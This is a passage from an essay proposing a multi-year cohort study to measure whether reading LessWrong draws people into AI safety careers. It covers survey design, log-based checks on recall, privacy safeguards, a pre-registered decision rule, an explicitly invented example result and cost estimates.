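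The sixth question, like the one suggested earlier, has respondents give a probability and then a year. MATS instead gave its alumni one option for an outcome that came more than six months sooner and another for an outcome that might never have happened otherwise, and at least one person chose both.

The seventh question tests how well people judge what they would do otherwise. MATS has asked its scholars how they would have spent the winter without the programme, but only rejected applicants find out whether their predictions were right. If they gave themselves a 30% chance on average of entering the field without the programme, and half of them are in it eighteen months later, applicants overrate how much they need the programme. They may then overrate how much they needed LessWrong too.

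Selectors should never see the answers, and the form should state this. Otherwise some applicants will list whatever they think the mentors like to read.

Everyone would answer a shorter version once a year. The most useful participants are those who start reading LessWrong during the study, because the team will have already recorded how interested they were in AI. If 6,000 people start as non-readers and 5% of the remaining non-readers begin reading the site each year, the study will have about 1,100 new readers after four years.

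### Checking memory against reading logs

People are bad at estimating how much time they spend online. A meta-analysis cited in *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* found that fewer than 10% of estimates came within 5% of the logged time. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students reported an average of 146 minutes of social media a day, but their logged average was 102. If LessWrong's readers overestimate as much, someone who reports 20 hours has read for about 14.

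It helps to ask people about events soon after they happen. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared 495 adolescents' estimates of their social media use with three weeks of phone logs. The estimates of recent use were close to the logs on average, but the estimates for the past year were not.

The team could check participants' answers against the date they opened a LessWrong account and any record the site has of what they read while logged in. To protect privacy, each participant would request her own record and send it to an independent data office, perhaps at a university. The office would convert the record to hours per month, replace her name with a random number, and send the researchers only the hours and the number. The researchers don't need post titles, which can reveal someone's politics or health. Participants should be able to refuse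 this step and stay in the study.

A log can prove that someone had read the site by a certain date, but it can't prove that she hadn't, because she may have read it without an account. If the earliest date in the log differs from the date she remembers first reading the site, the team should use the earlier one.

People could be identified even without their names because the field is so small. There may be only one Norwegian philosopher who joined in 2029, for example. The team shouldn't publish figures for any group of fewer than ten people. It also shouldn't share individual answers with the study's funder, since a large funder may be deciding on the same people's grants.

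Programmes collected their existing application files to choose fellows, not to study careers. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legal justification, and adding a consent box to new forms. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database that lets candidates see their own profiles and leave at any time. The study should give applicants the same options.

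### Five years of follow-up and a rule written first

Five years should be long enough to observe most entries into AI safety work. Kairos says the most promising people in its programmes now start having an impact within about five to nine months. Open Philanthropy thought that people in its 2020 survey had often taken two to four years to become seriously involved after hearing of the ideas.

The team can look up most jobs on public pages, so it can still track some participants who stop answering. When a participant gets a job, the team should also ask the hiring manager what would have happened if the participant hadn't applied. As Thomas-Walters points out, the field gains nothing from a placement if someone equally good would have filled the post.

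It's also worth asking people for permission to contact them much later. Doug McAdam used the Freedom Summer applications to study the volunteers twenty years on. According to a Contretemps review of his book, he wanted to know whether taking part had made them activists or whether they were already that sort of person.

For the main comparison, the team pairs each reader with a non-reader who has similar training and had the same interest in AI and the same career plans before the reader found LessWrong. Follow-up starts for both when the reader passes 20 hours of reading, or at enrolment if the reader had already passed 20 hours by then. The team should check whether these earlier readers give the same result as new readers, because they have to recall how interested in AI they were before they found LessWrong.

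R is the share of readers who enter the field divided by the share of their partners who do. If LessWrong accounts for a fifth of readers' entries, the other four-fifths would have happened anyway, so R = 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. The team calculates R after two years and after five, each with a 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. It publishes the following rule before it has any results.

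| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The five-year interval is entirely above 1, and the gap in percentage points is no smaller than at two years | Gateway (of at least a fifth if the interval is entirely above 1.25) |
| Readers enter much more often than non-readers overall, but the five-year interval for pairs includes 1 and stays below 1.25, with no clear lead at two years | Selection |
| The two-year interval is entirely above 1, but the five-year interval includes 1 and stays below 1.25 | Acceleration |
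| At least half of the readers who entered had decided on AI safety work before they started reading | Meeting place, possibly alongside another row |
| The five-year interval is entirely below 1 | The site puts people off |
| Anything else, or the team loses track of more than a fifth of either group | Open |

Any early interest in AI that the questionnaire misses will tend to raise R, so a low R is easier to trust than a high one. If the result suggests that LessWrong is a gateway, the team should also report the E-value, to show how strong the missed interest would have to be to explain the result.

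### An invented result

Suppose the study ends with these numbers:

| Group | People | In the field after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 3,200 | 192 (6%) | 320 (10%) |
| Their partners | 3,200 | 128 (4%) | 304 (9.5%) |
| Other non-readers | 3,600 | 18 (0.5%) | 36 (1%) |

Readers enter at twice the rate of non-readers as a whole (10% against 5%), but selection explains most of that gap, so it is not evidence of a large gateway effect. When readers are compared with their partners, R is 1.5 after two years (interval 1.21 to 1.87) and only 1.05 after five (0.91 to 1.22). The partners nearly caught up, so the rule favours acceleration. If 90 of the 320 readers who entered had decided to enter before they started reading, that would be 28%, too few to favour the meeting place.

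Now suppose only 256 partners had entered after five years. R would be 1.25, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.46, and the gap would be two percentage points, as it was at two years. The rule would then favour a gateway. But the site's share of readers' entries could be from about 6% to 32%, so even this study wouldn't settle whether that share was at least a fifth.

### Cost, and a version with two questions

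The full study would take about seven years: six months to prepare, a year to enrol people, five years of follow-up and six months of analysis. Paying 10,000 people $50 at the start and $20 for each of five yearly surveys would cost up to $1.5 million. Two full-time staff at $200,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $2.8 million. With another $500,000 for the data office, lawyers and coders, the total would be about $4.8 million.

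The study would cost more than twice what Lightcone needed for 2026, so it would be silly to run it only to decide whether to fund LessWrong. But the same answers could be used to test HPMOR, 80,000 Hours, student groups and every other source on the list. Kairos alone has just raised $50 million for two years of work, and a tenth of that would pay for the study.

Time may be a bigger problem than money. In a discussion under Thomas-Walters's audit, someone from MATS opposed drawing lots among applicants, arguing that the field probably has only a few years before AI matches human abilities. This plan doesn't change who gets a place, but its final results would arrive around the end of 2033. The two-year results would be ready in 2030, and if readers were not ahead by then, a large effect of either kind would already look doubtful.

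Programmes can do something useful much sooner by adding two questions to their application forms:

> 1. Where and in what year did you first come across the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe?
> 2. When did you first read LessWrong, if ever, and had you already decided to look for work in AI safety by then?

Eighteen months later, an analyst would look up which applicants, including those the programme rejected, work in AI safety. Kairos has already done this for its own participants. Its staff checked each match that an AI agent found, and identified about 80 people in full-time roles.

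The answers set an upper limit on how many people the site could have persuaded. Suppose 500 applicants enter the field and only 75 of them had read LessWrong before they decided to. The site then persuaded at most 15% of them, so the claim that its essays win over a fifth of newcomers is false for these programmes, and showing this doesn't require estimating a counterfactual. If 300 had read it first, the claim could still be true, but the high number of readers could also be due to a selection effect.

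This version would take a few hours from each programme and perhaps four months of an analyst's time, and it would cost well under $100,000. It is worth doing even if nobody funds the rest.

### What is lost from 2009 to 2018

Neither version can recover data that nobody recorded in LessWrong's first decade. Account dates and old emails can show when someone found the site, but a researcher can't measure how interested in AI someone was as a teenager in 2010 by asking them in 2027. People who read LessWrong briefly in those years and went into other careers, such as law, left hardly any record.

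The comparison group is mostly missing as well. The oldest programme in Thomas-Walters's audit dates from 2018, so none of the 17 programmes has records of rejected applicants from before then. Papers from those earlier years do little to fill the gap, because very few people were writing them. A reply under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a count of fewer than 20 new preprints and Alignment Forum posts in 2017, compared with more than 400 in 2022.

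A new study also can't show what the field would look like if Yudkowsky had never founded LessWrong, since its early readers may have influenced the choices open to non-readers too. The few dozen people who were working on AI safety by 2017 can still say how they entered the field, and someone should ask for their old emails while they still have them.
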